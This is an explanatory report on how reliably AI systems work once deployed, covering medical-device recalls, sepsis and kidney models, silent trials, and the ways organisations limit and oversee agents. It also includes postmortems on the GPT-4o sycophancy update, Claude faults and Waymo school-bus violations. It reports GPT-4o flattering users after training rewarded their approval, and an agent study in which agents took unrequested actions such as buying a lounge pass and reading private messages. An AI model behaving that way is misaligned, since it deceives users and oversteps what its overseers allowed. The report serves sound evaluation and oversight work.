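Untested devices may differ from tested ones in other ways, so a higher recall rate among them doesn't prove that missing validation causes recalls. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But they had recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of devices that are only software. Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for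 whether a device included hardware.

When Ren and colleagues adjusted for other differences between devices, most of the gap in recalls between those with and without a clinical study disappeared. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, they estimate a 4.9% chance of a recall in the first year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. The uncertainty ranges, 1.6% to 16.8% and 1.2% to 12.7%, largely overlap. However, the adjustment may hide part of a real effect, because it also covered problems reported after release, which poor testing could cause and which could lead to recalls.

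Differences in how widely devices are used could also explain part of the link. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Their devices may be worse, as Lee and colleagues suspect, citing investors' pressure for fast launches. The devices may also be in more hospitals, where they have more chances to fail and more people can notice. Neither study had data on use. Both also relied on public documents, so a device "without validation" may have had a study that its manufacturer never published.

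Lee and colleagues suggest requiring trials on new patients, or giving clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. An expiring clearance would work like a stage in a staged rollout.

Recalls also miss failures that nobody has to report. *AEGIS* notes that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual decline in performance, because a decline isn't a reportable event. A model can also perform poorly from the start without anyone noticing, especially if each hospital assumes that somebody else has tested it.

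### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, the patient-records software company Epic Systems released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

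*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 who developed sepsis. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, so a clinician would have had to examine about eight of them to find one case.

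The two sides had measured different things. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way learns to predict when clinicians will recognise sepsis, and they sometimes miss it. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong by its own definition, but thought the definition was of little use to hospitals or patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that results also varied widely in outside tests of the first model, from 0.47 to 0.83.

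Epic released a second version in 2022, using a different type of model that each hospital can tune on data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, while the first version ran in the background on the same patients. The new version did better in every health system, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. This is good evidence that the repair worked, and the results are close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported this time.

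False alarms remain common. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that began within the next 12 hours. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss far more cases than it expected.

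The 60% figure also excludes patients who met the definition of sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count, because the model can't give a reliable score that early without one. At Michigan, these were 30% of all sepsis patients. Counting them as missed would lower the share caught from 60% to 42%.

Hospitals have been slow to adopt the corrected second version. In August 2025, about three years after its release, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used it, but more than 100 organisations still used the first version. A deployer that measures only the newest version's reliability will overestimate how reliable the systems in use are.

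### Silent trials

A silent trial is the medical form of shadow running. The model makes predictions that clinicians don't see, and researchers later compare those predictions with what happened to the patients.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a model that reads kidney ultrasounds of infants with swollen kidneys. Many of these children recover on their own, but some have a blockage that needs surgery. The model was meant to tell the two groups apart early and spare some children invasive tests. It worked well on stored images, then failed completely in the clinic.

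| Test | AUROC | Blocked kidneys flagged | Other kidneys correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored images | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial's images, after repair | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

In the first silent trial, the model flagged every kidney. The team noticed that the new patients were younger and that more of the blocked kidneys were on the right side, but giving the model this information raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The team had trained the model on JPEG images, but the clinic's new images were PNG files. Converting them to JPEG raised the AUROC to 0.85.

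That result isn't independent, because the team had used the same images to find the fault. The second silent trial, with 202 patients, is stronger evidence that the repaired model worked on new cases. But in that trial the model still flagged 46% of the kidneys that didn't need surgery, and only about one in five of the kidneys it flagged was blocked.

No amount of testing on the original stored images would have revealed the file-format fault, because they were all JPEGs. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* (2026) explains that silent trials can also show whether data arrive on time, how often they are missing and whether a model would produce too many alerts. A bad model doesn't harm patients during a silent trial, but these trials, like any small pilot, tend to miss rare failures.

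Researchers don't always use silent trials fully. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical measures such as AUROC, but far fewer checked the outputs against verified clinical results, and relatively few discussed how people would work with the system. Associate Professor McCradden, who leads the wider project, says in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* that the researchers would like silent trials to become mandatory for medical AI.

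### How clinicians change the result

A silent trial can't show whether clinicians would act on a prediction. They may ignore a correct alert after many false ones, or they may trust the model too much and pay less attention to patients it hasn't flagged. Even an accurate prediction may do little to improve care. In the 2021 Michigan study, the first Epic model flagged 843 patients with sepsis, but clinicians gave 660 of them antibiotics on time. That left 183 patients, or 7% of all sepsis cases, whose late treatment an alert might have prevented. To learn how many of them would have been treated sooner, a hospital would have to show the alerts to some clinicians and compare the results.

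Accuracy is harder to measure once clinicians see the alerts. An alert may prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and a blood culture, and Wong, Currey and colleagues used those orders to identify suspected infections. The model could therefore seem more accurate partly because doctors responded to it. The team found that sepsis rates stayed in line with past rates after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. But all four health systems had already been using the first version's alerts, so the past rates did not show care without a model.

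Running both versions silently would have avoided the problem, but the hospitals depended on the alerts and couldn't turn them off. The best time for a hospital to run a silent trial is therefore before clinicians start relying on a system. It would still need a separate study to find out whether the alerts save lives. Wong, Currey and colleagues didn't try to measure that.

### Approving patches in advance

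A manufacturer that finds a fault after release may not be allowed to fix it immediately. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. Later changes generally need another submission. This protects patients from untested updates, but it can also leave them exposed to a known fault for longer.

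In 2019, the FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan. Once the FDA authorises it, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission for each one. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device, and the FDA reviews both together. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a December 2024 version, recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and what effects they could have.

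For the kidney model, a plan might allow retraining on images from new ultrasound machines, as long as the new version still flags at least 90% of blocked kidneys in a fixed test. The manufacturer could then release an update as soon as it passed the test. The manufacturer could fix the file-format fault this way only if the plan covered changes to image processing. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that some changes still need a new submission. A plan also doesn't allow a device to keep learning by itself without limits, or to take on a new medical purpose. These plans therefore speed up foreseeable repairs much more than unforeseen ones.

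An airline could put similar terms in its contract with the supplier of its refund assistant. The contract might let the supplier add a currency once the assistant passes 3,000 saved test cases, but require the airline's approval to replace the model.

### An update made under a plan

Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease. Its manufacturer, IMVARIA, used an authorised plan to add the patient's age, sex and lung capacity to the software's inputs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include company staff, compared the original and updated versions on the 300 patients from the original study.

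The new version detected 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, up from 34, and correctly cleared 191 of the 217 others, up from 188. The two versions disagreed on ten patients. Together, these figures imply that the update corrected eight diagnoses and introduced two errors, which the average scores alone would not reveal. The improvement was too small to rule out chance, but the plan didn't require a statistically significant improvement. The new version had to meet the original device's targets of detecting 30% of cases and clearing 80% of other patients, and to show that neither rate had fallen by more than 10 percentage points. It met both requirements, detecting 45% of cases and clearing 88% of the other patients.

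Using the same patients makes the comparison fairer, but if a manufacturer does this for every update, one may eventually pass because it happens to suit those 300 people. The patients' records also date from 2005 to 2018, so they can't show whether the new version works on scans from the latest machines. The kidney model failed because of this kind of difference between old and new images. A silent trial on current patients would be a useful addition to such a plan.

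Dabek and colleagues found that most makers of AI devices weren't using change control plans, which the researchers called a "missed opportunity" (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). Timing may be part of the reason, since the FDA authorised many of the devices before it finalised its guidance. There is too little experience with the plans to tell whether devices that have them get repairs sooner or have fewer recalls.

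Regulators are still extending the rules. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) describes new guidance from an international forum of device regulators, which aims to make software requirements more consistent across countries. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to test them before release and monitor them afterwards. A fixed test is harder to write for these devices because a model that answers in free text can be wrong in many more ways than one that flags a kidney.

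## How organisations limit the agents they deploy

Few office agents need a regulator's approval, so the organisations that use them decide how much the agents may do. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of those decisions. Between April and November 2025, the team interviewed 20 groups that run agents and collected 306 survey responses from people who build them. The survey figures in the table come from the 86 responses about agents already in production or in a pilot.

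| Practice | Share | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes at most 10 steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 survey responses |
| Agent takes fewer than 5 steps before a person steps in | 47% | 60 survey responses |
| People check whether outputs are correct | 74% | 31 survey responses |
| Main users are the organisation's own employees | 52% | 67 survey responses |
| Agent follows a fixed workflow | 80% | 20 interviewed teams |
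| Team has no formal benchmark for the agent | 75% | 20 interviewed teams |

Every survey question was optional, and the 74% figure for checking outputs comes from only 31 people. Even if they were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. The figure also includes experts who check outputs during development, so it doesn't mean that a person approves each action once an agent is in use.

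The sample wasn't random. Pan and colleagues found respondents mainly through AI events, an online course and professional networks, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. The researchers also looked for agents in use, so they left out agents that companies had tried and dropped. If the dropped agents had the same limits, the limits can't explain why the others stayed in use.

*AI Adoption Research*, a phone survey of 3,500 businesses for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has a more representative sample. Among businesses using AI, 84% said people check or add to its outputs at least to some extent, and 2% said nobody does. But only 16% of businesses used AI, and 7% of those used agents, so the answers mostly concern tools that write text. In finance, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 75% of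 firms used AI. Only about 2% of uses involved fully autonomous decisions, according to the news site The Stack.

### How much freedom users give agents

People may overstate how carefully they check an agent, so it is useful to compare what they say with usage logs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, which at the time asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions.

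Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to people no longer approving each action but watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but as Anthropic acknowledges, experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. The interruption rate doesn't include mistakes that nobody noticed.

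The company also used a Claude model to classify about a million actions by agents that its customers had built. It estimated that 80% came from agents with some safeguard, 73% had a person involved, and only 0.8% were irreversible. The model sometimes misclassified actions as having human involvement, so the first two figures are probably too high. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones, where an agent has more chances to go wrong.

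A user's trust is weak evidence of reliability, because one person sees few tasks. If a developer completes 750 sessions without losing a file, the rule of three implies only that the rate of lost files is below 1 in 250 sessions. A company whose staff run 5,000 sessions a day could still lose 20 files a day. Users who lose files early may also stop using the agent, which would leave the luckier users in the experienced group.

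An experienced user's success with an agent may come partly from the user's own expertise. In a later analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic found that sessions succeeded more often when people knew more about the subject they were working on. A manager who sees an expert get good results and then gives the same agent to a beginner should expect more failures.

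Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It compares METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours with Claude Code usage, where 99.9% of turns lasted less than about 42 minutes, but cautions that the two figures aren't directly comparable. METR's estimate is also for a 50% success rate, so a user who handed over five-hour tasks could expect about half of them to fail.

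### Fewer steps

A step limit stops an early error from spoiling a long task. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of steps. It would complete a 100-step task without an error 37% of the time. If a clerk checks the work after every ten steps and the agent repeats any block that contains an error, the agent needs about 111 steps on average to finish correctly. If the clerk checks only at the end and the agent starts again after each failure, it needs about 273 steps on average.

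The agent is just as likely to make an error at each step, but each error wastes ten steps of work instead of a hundred. The benefit depends on how many faulty blocks the clerk catches. If the clerk misses half of them, the agent completes the task correctly only about 60% of the time. A step limit also does not prevent harm that takes a single step, such as paying the wrong customer.

The drawback is that somebody has to be available throughout, so the agent can't work through the night. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed also limited the number of steps because of the complexity of the problem and the need for quick replies, so not every short workflow is a safety measure.

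### Read-only access

An agent with read-only access can't delete a database or send a payment, as long as the surrounding software enforces the restriction. An instruction in the prompt is much weaker, because the agent may not follow it. One team in Pan and colleagues' study lets its agent investigate faults and write bug reports, but engineers make any changes to the live system. The agent can still misidentify the faulty component, which wastes an engineer's time, or leads to a bad repair if the engineer believes the report.

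Software developers are comfortable with limiting agents to read-only access. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 98% said they were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, although 62% would never let an agent see sensitive data. Read-only access can still do harm. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 69% of agents retrieved confidential or sensitive data, and such an agent could still include a customer's details in the wrong report.

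Read-only access makes an agent much less useful when most of its work is taking action. A refund assistant that can't issue refunds saves a clerk some reading, but the clerk still has to handle every request. A sandbox, a closed copy of the system where the agent can make changes, is a compromise. Some of the interviewed teams use one, and they run automatic checks before any change reaches the live system. This prevents only the failures that the checks cover.

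### Human approval

An approval step prevents a failure only if the approver notices it. In a study described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

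In the earlier example of a two-week pilot with about 14 attempts to delete the wrong file, a reviewer with the same miss rate as these testers would let about 12 through.

The testers had less reason to be careful than most users, since they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study to explain why it was making the classifier the default. Willison agreed that the classifier was better than constant requests for approval, but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the commands. Adding a person would have helped very little, as the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed.

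People who aren't paid testers also approve requests by habit. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 34% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 21% said they approved them by default. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents causing problems with files, and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the permission request didn't include enough information for them to decide, for example because it named a script without describing what the script would do.

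People can also read a request and approve something they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned tasks. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40% of the unrequested ones. About a third of these participants let the agent buy a $25 airport lounge pass, and about a third let it read private messages.

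Some of these approvals may have been deliberate, since a traveller might welcome the lounge pass, and nobody was spending real money. But participants who could set rules in advance did worse, allowing 60% of the unrequested actions. Most had chosen "ask me" and then said yes when asked. They rated their control no lower than the other groups did, so a deployer shouldn't take users' confidence in an approval system as evidence that it works.

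Approval also takes time. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per action when they approved each one. At that speed, approving 10,000 refunds a day would take about 22 hours of clerks' time, and the clerks might still miss many of the bad ones.

Asking people for approval less often, and about larger decisions, may work better. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests for permission, though they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they found a mistake. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a similar distinction in Amazon's agent platform, which can either ask for a simple confirmation or hand the action to a person who can change it. An airline, for example, could pay small refunds automatically and have clerks examine large ones.

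### Narrow tasks

Narrowing an agent's task is the limit most likely to make it dependable. For example, an airline can stop its refund agent from handling foreign currencies if the agent fails only on those. This doesn't help if the agent fails at random, so the airline needs to test it repeatedly to find out which kind of failure it has.

One team in Pan and colleagues' study uses an agent to help clinicians get approval from insurers. The agent always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and then identifies risks. Developers can test each stage separately, which is much easier than testing an agent that chooses its own plan. The agent can still make a mistake within a stage, and the team may not learn of it until the insurer refuses to pay.

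Teams that use a second model to judge the agent's answers send those with low confidence scores to experts. Two of the teams also check a random sample of the answers with high scores, which can catch wrong answers that the second model scored highly.

A narrow agent turns away work it might have done well, and customers with unusual requests still wait for a clerk. Workflows built around one model can also be hard to update. One team had to keep running older models because newer ones broke its agent.

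### Spending caps

A cap of $50 per refund prevents a $5,000 mistake, but leaves the agent just as likely to make a $50 one. A cap on the daily total also limits the loss from a fault that affects every request. Suppose an airline's agent normally pays out $20,000 a day and the airline sets the cap at $30,000. If an update makes the agent refund everybody, payments stop at $30,000, but they also stop there when a storm cancels hundreds of flights and thousands of customers have valid claims.

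Spending caps block purchases based on price, whether or not the user wants them. A $20 cap would have blocked the lounge pass in Yan's experiment but not the $12 travel insurance, which 35% of participants who had to review every action accepted. A cap low enough to block both would probably have blocked the airport ride the user had requested.

### Pilots that never reach production

Surveys often report that most AI pilots stall, but this doesn't necessarily show that the systems are unreliable. The consultancy Deloitte found that only 25% of respondents had moved at least 40% of their AI pilots into production. This doesn't mean that 75% of pilots failed, because a company that put three of its ten pilots into production would fall below the 40% line, although it might be pleased with the result.

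The reasons given for stalling depend on who is asked. Anthropic, which sells agents, reports in its survey *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026* that the main challenges were integration with existing systems (46%), access to good data (42%) and managing change among staff (39%). CB Insights surveyed just over 40 customers of AI agents in March 2025, and nearly half named reliability as a concern, more than named any other (Lazzaro, 2025, *Some AI agent customers say reality doesn't match the hype*). Pan and colleagues also call reliability the main challenge, because 38% of 29 respondents ranked "core technical performance" first. That category also includes speed and the ability to handle more users.

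DSIT's survey has the best published method of these, but it covered adoption rather than failed pilots. The most common barriers were that businesses saw no need for AI or lacked the skills to use it. No survey here gives a sound estimate of how many pilots stop because the agent is unreliable. The categories also overlap. If an airline drops its assistant because its mistakes mean clerks spend too long checking refunds, a survey may record the reason as cost.

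### Whether limits close the reliability gap

Read-only access and spending caps mostly limit the consequences of the gap. The agent misjudges as many requests as before, but each mistake does less damage. Step limits and human approval can make the agent and its reviewer together more reliable than the agent alone, but only to the extent that the reviewer catches errors. Narrowing the task reduces the gap itself by withholding work that the agent can't do reliably.

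These limits don't improve the agent itself, so the gap can return when a deployer relaxes them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy can be a design decision rather than an inevitable result of greater capability. On that view, an airline that receives a better model can keep its old limits until it has evidence to support new ones.

Organisations can use reviewers' corrections to decide whether to give an agent more freedom, but the correction rate also depends on how carefully the reviewers check. If an airline's clerks change 2% of an AI assistant's refunds in the first month and 0.2% in the sixth, the assistant may have improved, or the clerks may have stopped looking. The airline can find out by adding 100 deliberately wrong refunds to the clerks' queue each month. If the clerks catch 90 in the first month and 88 in the sixth,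 the assistant has probably improved. If they catch only 10 in the sixth, the fall in corrections is no reason to give the assistant more freedom.

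## Incident reports of failures that passed early stages or survived repair

A release process can miss a fault that affects millions of people. OpenAI, Anthropic and Waymo have each described such a fault in enough detail to follow it through the stages of release. OpenAI measured the wrong thing, Anthropic took weeks to detect its faults, and Waymo's cars kept breaking the law after the company had repaired their software.

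### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over two days, starting on Thursday, April 24, 2025. ChatGPT then had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI monitored early use for two days and concluded on Sunday that the update had gone wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night to reduce the harm, then began a full rollback on Monday, April 28, which took about 24 hours.

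A change in training was part of the cause. Models like GPT-4o learn partly through reinforcement learning, which makes highly scored answers more likely. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main part of the score, which had limited sycophancy.

The small A/B test then relied partly on the same kind of rating. People often like answers that agree with them, so the fault probably improved the results. An airline that judged its refund assistant by customer satisfaction would have the same problem, because an assistant that paid every claim would score better than one that paid only valid claims. Testing it on ten times as many customers would only make the airline more certain of the wrong conclusion.

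A longer test might have helped if OpenAI had also changed what it measured. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It could have followed the same users for several weeks and asked whether they regretted acting on the model's advice. That would have been slow and expensive, but flattery would have distorted the results less.

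The fault would have been easiest to catch in offline testing. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour discourage sycophancy, but none of its release tests measured it. A basic test is easy to write. Developers can ask the model to judge each business plan twice, once for a user who loves the idea and once for a user who doubts it, and count how often the verdict changes to match the user's opinion.

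Expert testers came closest to finding the problem. Some sensed that something was off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI released the update because users in the A/B test liked it, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI's account leaves out how often testers had doubts about updates that turned out well, so the case for trusting testers is weaker than it seems in hindsight. If they had doubts about a third of updates, blocking every update they doubted would delay many good ones. A developer could instead keep such an update at the A/B stage until someone has written a test for the specific doubt.

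OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches based on testers' judgement, even when A/B test results look good. It also promised to announce small updates. It hadn't announced the sycophantic one because it expected the change to be subtle, so people who found ChatGPT strangely flattering had little reason to suspect a new version. The company has since begun replaying old conversations with new models, so it can measure a known fault without relying on users' ratings.

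### Three infrastructure faults in Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. The faults were in the systems that run Claude rather than in the models.

| Fault | Began | Repaired on Anthropic's own service | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | August 5 | September 4 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
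| Unlikely words and characters appeared | August 25 | September 2 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code |
| The most likely next word sometimes disappeared | August 25 or 26 | September 4 to 12 | Worse answers from Haiku 3.5 and possibly other models |

A fault that affects 0.8% of requests can affect many people. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Even if the share had stayed at 0.8% and each request had been independent, someone who made 45 requests would have had a 30% chance of this. In practice, once a request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-up messages usually went there too, so some users were affected much more than the average user.

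On September 9, *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quoted Anthropic's public notice that the fault had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. That share of requests gave Claude Code users little idea whether the fault had affected their own work.

Anthropic took most of a month to detect the fault. Users began to complain in early August, but the company couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual ones and didn't investigate until late August. On August 29, a routine change to how engineers spread requests across servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped that day, but the company didn't immediately connect them to the change. It corrected the routing on September 4, 30 days after the fault began.

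Anthropic already used benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and canary releases. The small share of affected requests helps explain why these checks missed the routing fault. Suppose Claude normally completes 80% of tasks, but only 60% when a request goes to the wrong server. With 0.8% of requests affected, the average falls to 79.84%. Engineers would need about a million tasks on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. With 16% affected, the average falls to 76.8%, and about 2,600 tasks on each version would be enough.

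Anthropic gives other reasons why its checks missed the faults. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so its benchmark scores barely changed. Privacy controls stopped engineers from reading conversations that had gone wrong unless users had submitted them as feedback. A canary release compares a new version with an old one, but the worst of the routing fault came from a change in server traffic. The company has since committed to running quality tests continuously on its live systems.

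A canary had a much better chance of catching the second fault, because software can easily count Thai characters in answers to English questions, and the normal number is close to zero. Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters after the incident.

The third fault appeared when engineers removed an old workaround. They had added it in December 2024, after finding that their software sometimes dropped the most likely next word. In August 2025, they removed it because they thought they had repaired the underlying cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely words. This fault was hard to reproduce, because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Bishop and Bloomfield's bound on failure rates assumes that a repair removes a fault. Here, the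 workaround hid a fault for eight months, so engineers who counted it as a repair would have overestimated the system's reliability.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Seven months later, in April 2026, Anthropic published a similar account. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about the company's coding program to three separate changes.

On March 4, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning Claude did before answering, because long delays sometimes made the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Users preferred the better results, and the company reversed the change on April 7. The tests had measured the loss in quality correctly, but the company misjudged how much users would mind.

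On March 26, Anthropic introduced a bug through a change meant to reduce computing costs. When a user returned after more than an hour, the program was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once. Instead, it cleared the reasoning on every turn after that, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and use by staff. It affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic fixed it on April 10.

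The third change, on April 16, added an instruction for Claude to keep its messages short. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regression. When engineers later removed the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop, and they withdrew the change on April 20. Nolan (2026) had already reported on the complaints in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, two days before the third change went out.

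Anthropic was evidently slow to detect this failure too, despite the measures it announced in 2025. Those measures may have helped it narrow the search, since it could immediately rule out the systems that had failed the year before, although it doesn't make that connection itself. This time it promised that more staff would use exactly the same version as the public. It also promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods", the equivalent of Azure's bake time, for any change that might make Claude less capable, which suggests that some changes had previously skipped those stages.

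### Waymo and stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on too early. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the regulator, NHTSA. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20 changed how they predicted other road users' behavior. The combination led some cars to treat a stopped school bus as a vehicle they were blocking, and to drive past it.

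Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September and recorded the first known case on September 22. On the same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around the front of a stopped bus and past its stop arm, near students getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 after a media report. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA judged in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that similar incidents had probably happened before.

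A small early stage of the rollout could easily have missed the fault. Waymo said in January 2026 that its cars handled thousands of school bus encounters a week (Carrier Management, 2026). Suppose the fleet met 2,000 stopped buses a week and the fault caused one violation in 1,000 encounters. If 5% of the cars had the new software, they would meet 100 buses a week and commit one violation every ten weeks, on average. Simulation was a better way to find the fault, because engineers can create thousands of encounters with stopped buses. The recall report doesn't describe what Waymo tested before the August release.

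Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On October 30, the company decided to issue a patch outside its normal schedule, and installed it in stages between November 5 and 17. It filed the recall on December 10 for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the patch. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

### Violations after the patch

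In November, Austin ISD, the city's school district, told Waymo that it had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo assured the district in a November 5 letter that software updates were in place. These five are weak evidence that the updates failed, because some of the cars may not have received them yet.

Later violations are stronger evidence. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district provided seven buses and a parking lot in early December so that Waymo could test two of its cars for four hours. Two or three more violations followed, and by mid-January the district had counted 24 in total.

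That makes five in the eight weeks after the district's November letter. At the earlier rate, there would have been about nine, allowing for two weeks of holidays. Even if the rate hadn't changed, five or fewer would occur by chance about 12% of the time. The patch may have reduced the problem, but it didn't end it.

At least one later violation had a different immediate cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes an incident in Austin on January 12. An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

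The November patch dealt with cars that moved off because they were apparently blocking a bus, so it couldn't correct a wrong answer from a remote worker.

### Where the investigations stand

The NTSB opened its investigation in January 2026 and later added another Austin violation, from March 25, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it in 2027 or early 2028.

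On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, which examines whether a repair was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the patch. NHTSA has not yet decided whether the patch was adequate or what caused the later incidents.

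Most incidents came after the patch, but the period after it was also much longer, so the patch may still have reduced the rate of incidents. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the patch and 30 in the 30 school weeks after it. The weekly rate would have fallen by more than half. Outsiders can't calculate the real change because the total is marked as confidential in NHTSA's filing, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out.

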